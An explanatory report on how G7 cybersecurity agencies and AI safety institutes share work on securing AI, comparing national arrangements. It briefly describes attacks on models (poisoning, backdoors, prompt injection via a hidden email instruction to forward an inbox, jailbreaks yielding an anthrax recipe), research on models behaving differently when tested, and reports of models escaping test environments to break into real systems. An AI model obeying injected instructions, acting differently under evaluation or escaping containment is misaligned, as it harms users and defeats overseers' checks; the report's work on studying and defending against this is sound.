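# How national cybersecurity agencies and AI safety institutes coordinate on securing AI: the G7 and other multinational initiatives since 2024

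## What securing AI involves and which institutions do it

Securing AI means protecting AI models, their data and the systems around them against theft, manipulation and disruption. Two kinds of public body work on it. National cybersecurity agencies, such as France's ANSSI, Germany's BSI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), protect their countries' networks, publish security guidance and deal with serious cyber incidents. Governments began setting up the newer AI safety institutes in late 2023 to test and study the most capable AI models. The British and American institutes have since dropped "safety" from their names. Since 2024 governments have tried to get the agencies and institutes to work together, at home and across borders, partly through the G7.

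### Three meanings of AI security

People use "AI security" to mean three different things, which ANSSI distinguishes in its overview *Artificial intelligence (AI)*. The first is attacks on AI systems, since these systems have the weaknesses of any software and some specific to AI. The second is attacks that use AI, in which criminals or states automate and vary the attacks they already carry out. The third is the use of AI for defence, for instance to detect intrusions faster than a human analyst could.

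Official texts often treat risks to AI systems and risks from them together. In a May 2026 declaration, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), where the members' cybersecurity agencies meet, made the "risks from and to advanced artificial intelligence" a priority. One paragraph of the declaration covers attackers who use language models, attackers who tamper with them, and AI tools that can help attackers or defenders find software flaws. *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025), a joint risk analysis by ANSSI and its foreign partners, has a narrower scope. It covers attacks on AI systems but not AI-enhanced tools, whether offensive or defensive.

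The distinction matters because different organizations have to fix each problem. If someone can trick a bank's chatbot into revealing customer data, the bank and its supplier have to change the chatbot. If attackers use AI to find security flaws in a hospital's servers, the hospital has to patch the servers, whether or not it uses AI itself.

Cybersecurity agencies have usually treated attacks on AI systems as an extension of software security and responded with guidance. Both kinds of institution work on attacks carried out with AI. The agencies track what attackers do, and the institutes measure what attackers could do with a given model. Defence with AI is almost entirely the agencies' work. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) describes several British projects. Project DROMOS, which uses frontier models to look for weaknesses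 in government networks, began as a four-week pilot, and the government then extended it to live systems. It found hundreds of potential security issues, some of them critical. The government has also put £60 million into the first phase of Cyber Shield, a planned national network of AI agents to detect and block attacks.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a chatbot to ignore its safeguards. Jailbreaks do not fit neatly under one meaning of securing AI, because the person who writes one is attacking an AI system, but often to get help attacking somebody else.

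### How attackers target AI systems

Security specialists judge any computer system by three properties. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read its information. Integrity means that nobody has altered the information, or the way the system behaves, without permission. Availability means that users can reach the system when they need it. All three properties apply to AI. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, breaches confidentiality. Someone who tampers with the training data breaches integrity, and someone who floods the model with queries to use up computing time reduces availability.

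*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) notes that machine-learning researchers tend to write "privacy" where cybersecurity specialists write "confidentiality". The taxonomy, issued by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is partly an attempt to give the two communities a common set of terms. Its six authors included staff from NIST's Computer Security Division and from both the American and the British AI institutes. For generative AI, the taxonomy adds misuse as an attacker's goal, to cover jailbreaks and similar ways around a developer's protections.

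Four types of attack come up throughout the official literature.

In data poisoning, an attacker alters the training data or the model's parameters before or during training so that the model later misbehaves, either generally or on a chosen trigger. (Vassilev and colleagues call tampering with the parameters "model poisoning".) In an early example from 2008, researchers wrote spam containing long runs of words from legitimate email, and a filter that learned from these messages started to block genuine mail. Routine accuracy checks will usually catch damage that broad. A backdoor is harder to find because the model works normally until an input contains the attacker's trigger.

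In an extraction attack, which happens after training, the attacker recovers something the owner meant to keep secret, such as the model's parameters, configuration or training data. For example, if a hospital trains a model on patient records and lets outside doctors query it, someone with only the doctors' level of access might be able to work out that a particular patient's record was in the training set, or extract parts of that record.

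In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the input and leaves the model unchanged. Researchers have altered images of stop signs so that a vision system took them for speed limit signs. In the second half of 2020, the American identity-checking service ID.me counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face verification with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people, mostly to claim pandemic unemployment benefits. Vassilev and colleagues also cite a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which attackers had evaded by cropping, masking or blurring images. Neither group of attackers seems to have used the mathematical optimisation common in research papers.

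In a prompt injection attack, the attacker hides instructions in material that a language model will read, and the model follows them instead of its user's. This works because the model reads instructions and data in the same form. For example, an employee might ask an assistant to summarise an email that contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to forward the contents of the inbox. The harm depends on what the model is connected to. ANSSI and its partners were most worried about AI systems linked to industrial equipment, where a hidden instruction could have physical effects.

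Much of AI security does not involve these techniques. Models run on servers, use open-source libraries and rely on suppliers, and an intruder who gets into the hosting infrastructure can copy or alter a model without knowing any machine learning. Cybersecurity agencies are familiar with such risks. Attacks specific to AI are less familiar, chiefly because they lack a dependable fix. When a vendor finds a flaw in ordinary software, it can normally write a patch, and the agency can tell everyone to install it. Vassilev and colleagues found that most defences for machine learning rest on trial and error, with no mathematical guarantee. They describe one research team that got past 13 published defences against evasion and another that defeated 10 methods of detecting it. More robust defences tend to reduce accuracy and require more computing power. An agency can still advise organisations to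 limit what an AI system may do and to check what it does, but it cannot promise that these measures will remove the vulnerability.

### What each kind of institution does

Cybersecurity agencies take reports from victims, help the worst affected, issue alerts, update their guidance and run certification schemes. The NCSC writes advice for everyone from families to large companies, publishes analyses of malicious software, lists suppliers whose services it has assured, and oversees Cyber Essentials, a certificate for basic protections. In the year to August 2025 it received 1,727 incident tips and gave support in 429 cases, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK: NCSC Reports 130% Spike in "Nationally Significant" Cyber Incidents*. The agency classed 204 of them as nationally significant, up from 89 the year before. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*,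 the defence think tank's account of a lecture by the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, reports more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure in the year to May 2026, about three quarters of them with suspected links to states.

This workload shapes how such an agency sees AI. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, the NCSC judged that AI was unlikely to change what hostile actors want but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. According to Martin, Horne said that autumn that AI exposes weaknesses organisations have put up with for years, including flaws that already have a patch.

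AI safety institutes focus on the models themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading systems before and after release and reports its findings to the developers and to government. To measure a model's ability to carry out cyber attacks, AISI has it attack a simulated network, called a "range". In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), AISI reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest range in every completed run, even though staff had not deliberately built in a way to do so. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result measures their capability but doesn't show what a member of the public could get the released product to do.

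Red-teaming tests whether the safeguards hold. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four AISI specialists who asked a chatbot how to make anthrax. When it refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it produced a recipe. The same team took about six hours to get hacking tips from what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot. AISI reports such findings to the company, which tries to fix the weakness.

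The institutes also do measurement research, which their tests depend on. AISI, for example, studies whether models recognise that they are being tested and behave differently as a result. If they do, a good score may be weak evidence that a model is safe. AISI also publishes its testing software, Inspect, for other researchers to use.

Britain's NCSC and AISI show how far the two kinds of institution differ in staff and working habits. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and describes itself as a startup inside government. It has more than 100 technical staff, many from AI companies and universities, and a budget of £66 million a year. The New York Times put the 2026 budget of AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), at about $10 million. AISI pays staff below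 the senior ranks up to £145,000, which is high for the civil service but far less than the pay packages some recruits turned down.

The institutes' weak point is their limited powers. AISI has no regulatory authority, so it can test only what companies agree to show it. Accounts of its access differ somewhat: the institute says it has privileged access to companies' development approaches, while The New York Times reported that its researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained. These accounts may both be true, of different companies or different kinds of detail. Cybersecurity agencies have other sources of information, including reports from victims and, in the NCSC's case, the intelligence service it belongs to. Some also play a role in regulation; ANSSI promotes the use of existing cyber rules and the drafting of new ones for AI.

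The institutions overlap somewhat. AISI's interim director, Adam Beaumont, used to be GCHQ's chief AI officer, and the institute consulted the NCSC when designing its harder cyber ranges.

### The G7 and the main dates

The G7 brings together the leaders of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. The French Foreign Ministry's *France’s action in the G7* (2026) describes it as an informal forum with no legal existence and no permanent secretariat. Its declarations are therefore political commitments that are not legally binding. The presidency rotates every year. Italy held it in 2024, Canada in 2025 and France in 2026, and the United States takes over in 2027. The presiding country organises the meetings and pays for the work, so it has a large influence on the group's priorities. Projects often continue after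 the presidency that began them has ended.

The main events from late 2023 to December 2026 are these:

- **November 2023:** The UK announces its AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit. The NCSC and its US counterpart, CISA, publish guidelines for secure AI development with more than 20 international partners.
- **May 2024:** The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group holds its first meeting, in Rome, as recorded in ANSSI's *The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group*.
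- **February 2025:** ANSSI and agencies from 18 other countries publish their joint risk analysis for the Paris AI Action Summit.
- **March 2025:** NIST issues its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.
- **January 2026:** France takes over the G7 presidency, and ANSSI the chair of the working group.
- **April 2026:** Anthropic announces Mythos, a model it withholds from the public because of its hacking ability. AISI publishes test results six days later.
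- **May 2026:** The G7 agencies publish a list of minimum elements for an AI system's inventory of parts, then their Paris declaration. The G7 Digital and Technology Ministers' *G7 Ministerial Declaration on Digital & Technology* (2026) follows on 29 May, with secure AI as its first priority.
- **June 2026:** The Five Eyes intelligence alliance warns that AI will transform cyber attack and defence within months. G7 leaders discuss access to advanced AI at Évian, as reported in DPA's *G7 leaders seek common ground on AI access and safeguards* (2026).
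- **November 2026:** The NCSC warns of a possible unprecedented rise in cyber incidents in the coming months.
- **December 2026:** AISI publishes its Zero Energy results, and the NCSC calls for a response in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

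## How countries divide the work between cyber agencies and AI institutes

The G7 has no staff of its own, so its work on securing AI depends on its members' national bodies, which are organized in different ways. France has made its cybersecurity agency a member of its AI institute. The United Kingdom runs the two bodies separately, under different ministers. The United States also has separate bodies, and in 2026 the White House twice changed which bodies lead. Germany and Italy each have a cybersecurity agency but no separate AI safety institute.

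Each country needs organizations to test advanced models, write security guidance, respond to attacks and enforce the law. The institutes that test models mostly lack enforcement powers, which matter most when a company doesn't want to cooperate.

### France: an institute made of existing bodies

The French government launched INESIA, its national institute for AI evaluation and security, on 31 January 2025, a few days before the Paris AI Action Summit. Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025) explains that the government did not create a new legal structure for it. INESIA is a partnership of four existing public bodies: ANSSI; Inria, the national research institute for computer science; LNE, the national metrology and testing laboratory; and PEReN, a team of data specialists who help regulators examine digital services.

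The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN) and the Directorate General for Enterprise (DGE) steer INESIA. The SGDSN coordinates security policy for the prime minister, and the DGE is part of the economy ministry. ANSSI is a member of INESIA and reports to the SGDSN, so the cybersecurity side is represented both among the members and in the leadership.

INESIA works on three subjects, according to ANSSI's *Rapport d'activité 2025*: support for AI regulation, systemic risks, and the performance and reliability of models. LNE, one of its members, has specialised in measuring AI for more than 15 years and has carried out over 1,500 evaluations of language systems, image systems and robots (LNE, 2025). Much of that work predates today's frontier models, and checking that a product performs as its maker promises takes different skills from testing whether a model can break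 into a network.

ANSSI brings knowledge of attackers and the systems they attack. It began working on AI in 2017, at first mainly researching intrusion detection, and widened its scope in 2022. It gives priority to protecting AI systems themselves, one of the three meanings of AI security. In 2025 it worked on methods for evaluating and certifying AI systems and helped government departments deploy Albert, a generative AI tool the state developed for its own use. It also writes France's security guidance on AI.

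ANSSI alone remains responsible for responding to incidents. Its operations division runs CERT-FR, the national incident response centre. In 2025 the agency handled 3,586 security events and confirmed that an attacker had successfully acted on the victim's systems in 1,366 of them. It had 658 staff and a budget of €44.2 million excluding salaries, including €16.3 million added by a budget amendment in September 2025 to start carrying out the new national cybersecurity strategy. The French Senate put the 2026 budget of the SGDSN, which covers ANSSI and several other services, at €318 million, up €23 million.

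ANSSI differs from Britain's NCSC because France separates defensive from offensive cyber work and gives ANSSI only the defensive part. ANSSI meets the intelligence services, the armed forces' cyber command and the foreign ministry in a coordination centre for cyber crises called C4. So INESIA has a cybersecurity agency among its members but no intelligence agency. INESIA presumably depends on ANSSI and the SGDSN for secret information about attackers.

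Other bodies hold most of the legal powers over AI. France has to enforce the EU's AI Act, which sets rules for AI products according to their risk. In September 2025 the government chose to give this work to the authorities that already supervise each sector, with the DGE and the consumer protection directorate coordinating them. ANSSI advises these authorities on cybersecurity, and they will consult PEReN on performance and robustness. ANSSI and PEReN are both members of INESIA, and the DGE is one of its two supervisors. INESIA itself has no legal structure of its own, so it cannot fine companies or order them to hand over models.

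The members also worked together outside INESIA. Inria, LNE and PEReN co-signed the risk analysis that ANSSI presented on 7 February 2025, a week after the institute's launch, according to ANSSI. In June 2025 ANSSI and PEReN joined the French data protection authority and a national research programme in PANAME, a project to build an open-source library for testing whether an AI model reveals personal data from its training set. These projects suggest that INESIA gave a name and a common leadership to people who were already cooperating. It's hard to tell what else it has added, because ANSSI's account of 2025 describes the institute's structure and aims but doesn't mention any specific model that INESIA tested.

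### The United Kingdom: two bodies under different ministers

AISI tests models, and the NCSC writes security guidance and responds to incidents. AISI answers to the technology secretary, while the NCSC, as part of GCHQ, answers to the foreign secretary. Neither regulates AI developers. Regulators for each sector, such as energy or transport, enforce the UK's network security rules, and the NCSC gives them technical advice.

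In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI), bringing its subject closer to the NCSC's. It also announced a team on criminal misuse of AI, run jointly with the Home Office, and said that AISI would draw on the NCSC's expertise. The renaming did not merge the two organisations or move AISI into the intelligence community.

Their joint research is based at the Laboratory for AI Security Research, which the government announced in November 2024 with initial funding of £8.22 million. Its partners include GCHQ, the NCSC, AISI, the defence ministry's science laboratory, the Alan Turing Institute and the universities of Oxford and Belfast. The laboratory studies how AI affects national security, including attacks on AI systems. NCSC specialists and academics can do research there that may take years, which is hard to do within an agency that handles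 several nationally significant incidents a week.

In September 2025, researchers from the NCSC and AISI jointly examined whether the methods software companies use to receive reports of security flaws would also work for jailbreaks. This required both the NCSC's knowledge of how disclosure schemes work in practice and the AISI testers' knowledge of how people get round a model's safeguards.

The division of labour was visible in December 2026, when AISI published its Zero Energy results and the NCSC called on organisations to respond to AI's growing offensive ability. Someone running a hospital network can do little with a test-range score and needs the NCSC to turn it into advice. The two bodies therefore need to talk early enough for that advice to be ready.

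Much of this link depends on informal contacts and on people such as AISI's interim director, who came from GCHQ. Such contacts allow quick coordination, but they may weaken when the people involved leave their jobs.

### The United States: a testing hub and a changing leadership

In the United States, three main bodies share the work. CAISI, the successor to the US AI Safety Institute, tests models. It is part of NIST, a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and standards but does not regulate. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, protects civilian government networks and helps the operators of critical infrastructure. The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, collects signals intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive systems. In 2023 the NSA set up an AI Security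 Center, which writes guidance with CISA and foreign agencies on protecting AI systems and their data.

CAISI has changed its name twice. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general. NIST now uses the new name and the abbreviation "SI", for instance in its *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a request for comments on a draft about measuring how much AI helps its users. Most of the documents that define the centre's work still call it CAISI.

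CAISI's mandate is broad for such a small organisation. NIST describes it as industry's main federal point of contact for testing and research on frontier AI, with seventeen tasks under the administration's AI Action Plan. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and renegotiated earlier ones. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often gave it versions with weakened or removed safeguards so testers could see what the underlying model could do.

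CAISI gets part of its capacity from partners. In a March presentation to its advisory committee, NIST (2026) listed agreements with universities, think tanks and testing companies, and a consortium of more than 290 organisations. One partner, Scale AI, wrote a 600-question chemistry test after the government chose the subject. NIST also listed Britain's AISI among the partners that have a memorandum of understanding with CAISI. Such memoranda can cover access to models before release and confidential sharing of test results.

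#### TRAINS

The formal link between CAISI and the security agencies is a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security, or TRAINS. The AI Safety Institute set it up in November 2024, and its successor still chaired it in 2026. The founding members, listed in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, were:

- the Defense Department, including the NSA and the department's digital and AI office
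- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories
- the Department of Homeland Security, including CISA
- the National Institutes of Health

The members' job was to develop tests, assess national security risks together and run red-teaming exercises. The taskforce draws on many agencies because none has enough expertise alone. CAISI's staff can measure how a model answers a question about a nuclear or biological hazard, but they need an expert from a national laboratory to judge whether the answer is dangerous. The taskforce also passes CAISI's findings to agencies that can use them.

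TRAINS continued after the change of administration and grew. By May 2026, it had participants from more than ten agencies, and evaluators from elsewhere in government could take part in CAISI's tests. The May agreements with developers also allowed testing in classified environments, which is important for cyber and weapons risks because the government may not want to reveal the test questions or the answers.

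#### The changes of 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a second route for testing frontier models, focused on cybersecurity. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the NSA decides whether a system counts as a "covered frontier model", after consulting CISA's director and White House officials. The decision is based on a classified benchmarking process. Developers can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies, and can then give the government early access to the model under confidentiality rules.

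The order also changed who designs the system. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, the Treasury, the NSA and CISA had 60 days to draw up the voluntary framework and had to consult several bodies, including NIST. This formally demoted CAISI, which until then had described itself as the government's central hub for testing. The practical effect may be smaller, because assessments under the order could build on CAISI's existing evaluations, as another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), noted. The NSA would then base its decisions about which models matter partly on CAISI's measurements.

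According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the order is part of a shift from making models behave in line with human values towards protecting AI from outside threats such as cyberattacks. The choice of agencies is consistent with that shift, though the framework addresses a different danger, the damage that models could do to other people's systems. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the White House finished the framework by the August deadline. Participation remained voluntary. The administration stressed that agencies could not use the framework to create a licensing or preclearance system, according to GovCIO Media.

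The order also gave work to CISA, which can issue binding directives to civilian federal agencies. CISA must use these directives to speed up the defence of the agencies' systems, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The directives give CISA no authority over the company that makes a model or over a private hospital that uses one.

The leadership changed again in October, when Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, critical infrastructure operators and civil society. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that its two heads are Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. The commission enforces consumer protection law, so an agency with legal powers now shares the lead. The public plans did not include CISA. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller,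 2026) reports experts' warnings that the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA, the agency that usually deals with them.

CISA still took part in the government's AI work, however. On 16 October, less than two weeks after the announcement, it published guidance with the NSA and CAISI on the closed environments in which developers test their models. Over the summer, models from several companies had escaped from such environments and broken into real organisations' systems. CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) called the document the federal government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on the subject. It recommends technical barriers, outside monitoring, independent auditors and rules for shutting a test down. The topic draws on the expertise of all three agencies, since CAISI studies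 how models behave under test, while CISA and the NSA know how to isolate and monitor a network.

The guidance and the testing are both voluntary. That same week, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds urged the administration to mandate federal safety standards and independent testing, according to CyberScoop's *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (2026).

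By late 2026, a developer could be dealing with CAISI under its own testing agreement, with the NSA under the June framework, and with the new task force on wider policy. It is unclear from the public documents how TRAINS fits with the two later arrangements.

### Germany, Italy, Japan, Canada and the European Union

Germany has no separate AI safety institute. The BSI, which falls under the interior ministry, writes guidance on AI security, does its own technical research and handles serious cyber incidents. Since December 2025 it has also supervised about 29,500 organisations under the German law that implements NIS 2, the EU's directive on network security. Its powers over those organisations concern the security of their systems, whether or not they use AI. The government's 2025 draft law for implementing the AI Act gave the main supervisory role to the Federal Network Agency, which regulates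 telecommunications and energy networks. No German body has AISI's task of routinely testing frontier models before release.

Italy has no separate institute either, but it has given its cybersecurity agency more power over AI. The National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN) reports to the prime minister's office and runs the national incident response team. Law 132 of September 2025 made it the market surveillance authority for AI, with powers to inspect and impose penalties. The ACN can therefore write security advice, help the victim of an attack and investigate the supplier of the AI system involved. A second agency, AgID, promotes the use of AI and oversees the bodies that assess whether AI products meet the rules.

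Japan set up its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public body that already worked on computer security and received reports of software flaws. The institute publishes guides to evaluating and red-teaming AI systems. It has no power to punish companies, and Japan's AI law of 2025 relies mainly on voluntary cooperation. A separate body, the National Cybersecurity Office, leads national cyber policy and replaced an earlier centre in July 2025. The office and the institute meet in a council of ministries and agencies that oversees the institute's work.

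Canada divides the work much as Britain does. The government launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute in November 2024, with C$50 million over five years, and placed it in the industry ministry. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, which writes guidance and responds to incidents, is part of the signals intelligence agency. The institute focuses more on funding research than Britain's AISI does. It funds independent academics through the research organisation CIFAR, and the National Research Council runs projects on government priorities. Neither body regulates AI developers. A bill that would have set rules for high-impact AI systems lapsed in January 2025, when Parliament's session ended.

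The EU has the strongest legal powers, and no G7 country has given its AI institute comparable authority. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Developers of the most capable models must test them, protect them against theft and attack, and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, run its own evaluation of a model, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

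The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, is a separate body that advises governments, publishes analyses and supports the networks through which national agencies exchange information and manage crises. The national agencies handle the incidents. ENISA has no power over AI developers, but the AI Act gives it a permanent seat on the forum that advises the Commission.

### The arrangements side by side

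| | Tests of frontier models | AI security guidance | Incident response | Legal powers | Link between the two sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | INESIA | ANSSI | ANSSI, through CERT-FR | Sector authorities for the AI Act, with advice from ANSSI and PEReN | ANSSI is a member of INESIA; its parent body co-steers the institute |
| United Kingdom | AISI, by agreement with companies | NCSC | NCSC | Sector regulators for network security; none for AISI over developers | Joint research laboratory, shared projects and movement of staff |
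| United States | CAISI by agreement; NSA designates covered models | CISA, NSA and CAISI | CISA for civilian networks | CISA over civilian federal agencies; Federal Trade Commission on consumer protection | TRAINS, joint guidance and, since October 2026, a White House task force |
| Germany | No separate institute | BSI | BSI | BSI for network security; Federal Network Agency for the AI Act in the 2025 draft law | None needed at national level |
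| Italy | No separate institute | ACN | ACN | ACN, with powers to inspect and penalise | None needed at national level |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute, mainly methods and guides | AI Safety Institute and National Cybersecurity Office | National Cybersecurity Office coordinates | No penalties under the 2025 AI law | Council of ministries; institute housed in IPA |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute, mainly research | Canadian Centre for Cyber Security | Canadian Centre for Cyber Security | Neither body regulates AI developers | Separate departments |
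| European Union | AI Office | ENISA, beside national agencies | National agencies, with ENISA's support | AI Office, including fines | ENISA's seat on the advisory forum |

The table omits budgets because the published figures measure different things. AISI's budget pays for an institute that almost exclusively studies AI. ANSSI's budget excludes salaries and covers all of French cyber defence, and the Canadian figure spans five years.

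### What each arrangement makes easier or harder

#### The cyber agency inside the institute

France is the only G7 country with this arrangement. The main advantage is that people who know how attackers behave can help decide what the institute studies, without a separate agreement between two organisations. The government also saved time, because INESIA could start with four organisations that already had staff and money, whereas setting up a new public body takes legislation or at least a long negotiation over both.

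INESIA relies on its members' staff, so its work depends on their other priorities. ANSSI lists seven priorities for its AI work. One is following the institute's development, and others include certification, training and help for government departments. When a serious attack occurs, ANSSI's specialists will probably have to deal with it first, whereas an institute with its own staff can keep testing models during a crisis. A company that wants to offer a model for testing may also be less sure whom to call, although the SGDSN and the DGE could solve that by naming a single contact.

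ANSSI's priorities could also narrow INESIA's agenda. ANSSI focuses most on protecting AI systems from attack, while INESIA's work on systemic risks should include harm that models cause without being attacked. The other members, Inria, LNE and PEReN, provide some balance, but there is little evidence yet on how the members decide which risks to prioritise.

#### Two bodies with a link between them

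Britain, the United States and Canada keep their cyber agencies and AI institutes separate, and Japan and the EU do so more loosely. Separation helps an institute recruit, because AISI's higher pay and jobs devoted to studying models would be harder to offer inside an intelligence agency, with its vetting and secrecy.

Separation may also make companies more willing to cooperate. Developers have given CAISI models without safeguards, which they might hesitate to give an agency that could later fine them. The EU's experience will test this idea, because its AI Office can both evaluate models and fine developers. Its power to fine is only a few months old, so it's too early to say whether developers have become more guarded.

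This arrangement is weak because governments can bypass the link between their cyber agencies and AI institutes. CISA was a founding member of TRAINS and had a formal part in the June 2026 order, yet the White House left it out of its public plans for the task force four months later. NIST, which had led the interagency work on testing, became one of several bodies consulted on the new framework. The joint guidance of October suggests that the working relationships continued despite these changes. But foreign partners that had come to treat CAISI as their US contact for AI testing now have to work out how much authority it has.

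The links also vary in strength. TRAINS has a chair, a list of members and defined tasks, so an agency can see when it has been left out. The British link is looser but has so far been more stable. This may be due more to the continuity of British policy than to the link's design, because no British government has yet tried to move the work elsewhere.

#### The cyber agency alone

In Germany and Italy, a company whose AI system is attacked goes to the same agency that wrote the guidance, so neither country has to link two bodies. Italy's agency, the ACN, can also penalise suppliers. This could discourage some companies from asking it for help, a common problem for agencies that both help companies and enforce rules.

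These countries lack their own measurements of what frontier models can do. The BSI can warn German organisations that AI makes attackers faster, but it has to rely on developers, the AI Office or foreign institutes such as AISI for evidence on the newest models. Building that capacity at home would be expensive, and several EU members doing it separately would duplicate much of the work. Relying on the EU is reasonable for general-purpose models, where the AI Office already has the legal powers. It is less satisfactory for cyber threats that involve national security, because EU members largely keep national security matters to themselves.

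The gap also affects which meetings each country can attend. All seven G7 countries can send a cybersecurity agency to the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group. When France joined the international network of AI safety institutes in 2025, the other members included the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and the European Commission. Germany and Italy had no institute, so they took part through the Commission.

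## How the G7 divides the work among its groups

The G7 has a group in which cybersecurity agencies meet, but none for AI safety institutes. Four groups work on AI security, each with its own officials: the Digital and Technology Working Group, the Cybersecurity Working Group, the finance ministries' Cyber Expert Group and the foreign ministries' Ise-Shima Cyber Group. France listed all four in a footnote to its October 2026 statement on frontier AI, and in the same statement raised the option of a more senior group to connect them. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*, by the Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026), summarises the statement from the Japanese government's provisional translation.

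### The four channels

| Group | Who attends | Whom it answers to | Main products | Link to AI safety institutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital and Technology Working Group | Officials who work on digital policy | Digital and technology ministers | Ministerial declarations; the Hiroshima reporting framework | Talks that include members of the International Network, announced in May 2026 |
| Cybersecurity Working Group | National cybersecurity agencies and centres | The year's presidency; no ministers' meeting of its own | The SBOM for AI; texts on encryption | No formal link known, though ANSSI, its chair in 2026, belongs to INESIA |
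| Cyber Expert Group | Cyber specialists from finance ministries, central banks and supervisors | Finance ministers and central bank governors | Statements on cyber risk in finance, including one on AI | No formal link known |
| Ise-Shima Cyber Group | Diplomats | Foreign ministers | Advice on how states behave in cyberspace | No formal link known |

The digital ministers have the widest agenda, which also covers semiconductors, energy, small businesses and children's safety online. Governments send different kinds of ministers. The Japanese Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Meeting* (2026) records that one of the ministry's state ministers attended in May, while Canada has a minister for AI.

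Their longest-running project on AI is the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan began in 2023 to develop international rules for advanced systems. It produced a code of conduct for developers, and since 2025 companies have been able to report publicly, in a common format, on how they follow it. Nineteen organisations answered the first round, and 31 had answered the revised version by October 2026, according to 春夏冬. The common format makes companies' practices easier to compare, but reporting is voluntary and companies write their own answers, so the reports can't replace a test of the model.

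The Cybersecurity Working Group doesn't clearly fall under any one G7 minister. Its members answer to different parts of government in different countries. According to ANSSI, the group meets under the authority of the G7 presidency. The digital ministers mentioned its work in their last two declarations, but they don't appear to direct it. This probably makes it easier for the agencies to agree on technical texts, but it also means that no G7 minister is responsible for making sure anyone uses them.

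The finance group has a clearer line of command. The G7 Cyber Expert Group (2025) advises finance ministers and central bank governors, and issued a statement on AI and cybersecurity in September 2025. The finance track now also plans tabletop exercises on AI risks, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026). Some of the group's members supervise banks in their own countries and have legal powers over them. They can therefore pass views agreed in the G7 on to banks through ordinary supervision, even though the G7 text is not binding.

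The Ise-Shima Cyber Group, named after the site of the 2016 G7 summit in Japan, is made up of diplomats who deal with the behaviour of states in cyberspace. The foreign ministers' interest in cyberspace is broader than AI. At their November 2026 meeting, the G7 Foreign Ministers (2026) welcomed projects to strengthen Ukraine's civilian cyber defences. Diplomats would matter for securing AI if, for example, a state stole a model's weights and the G7 governments had to decide whether to accuse it publicly.

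### The Cybersecurity Working Group from Rome to Paris

Before 2024, finance officials and diplomats each had a G7 cyber group, but the agencies that handle cyberattacks did not. Italy proposed one during its G7 presidency, and it first met in Rome in May 2024. Its members wanted to share threat analyses and experience, set common priorities and contribute to joint guidelines. Besides AI, their early subjects were connected devices, the move to quantum-resistant encryption, and ways to build skills and make products secure from the design stage.

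Canada took over the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group in 2025. Sami Khoury of the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's signals intelligence agency, and Colin MacSween co-chaired it. They planned a second meeting for the autumn to finish the year's work before France took over (G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, 2025).

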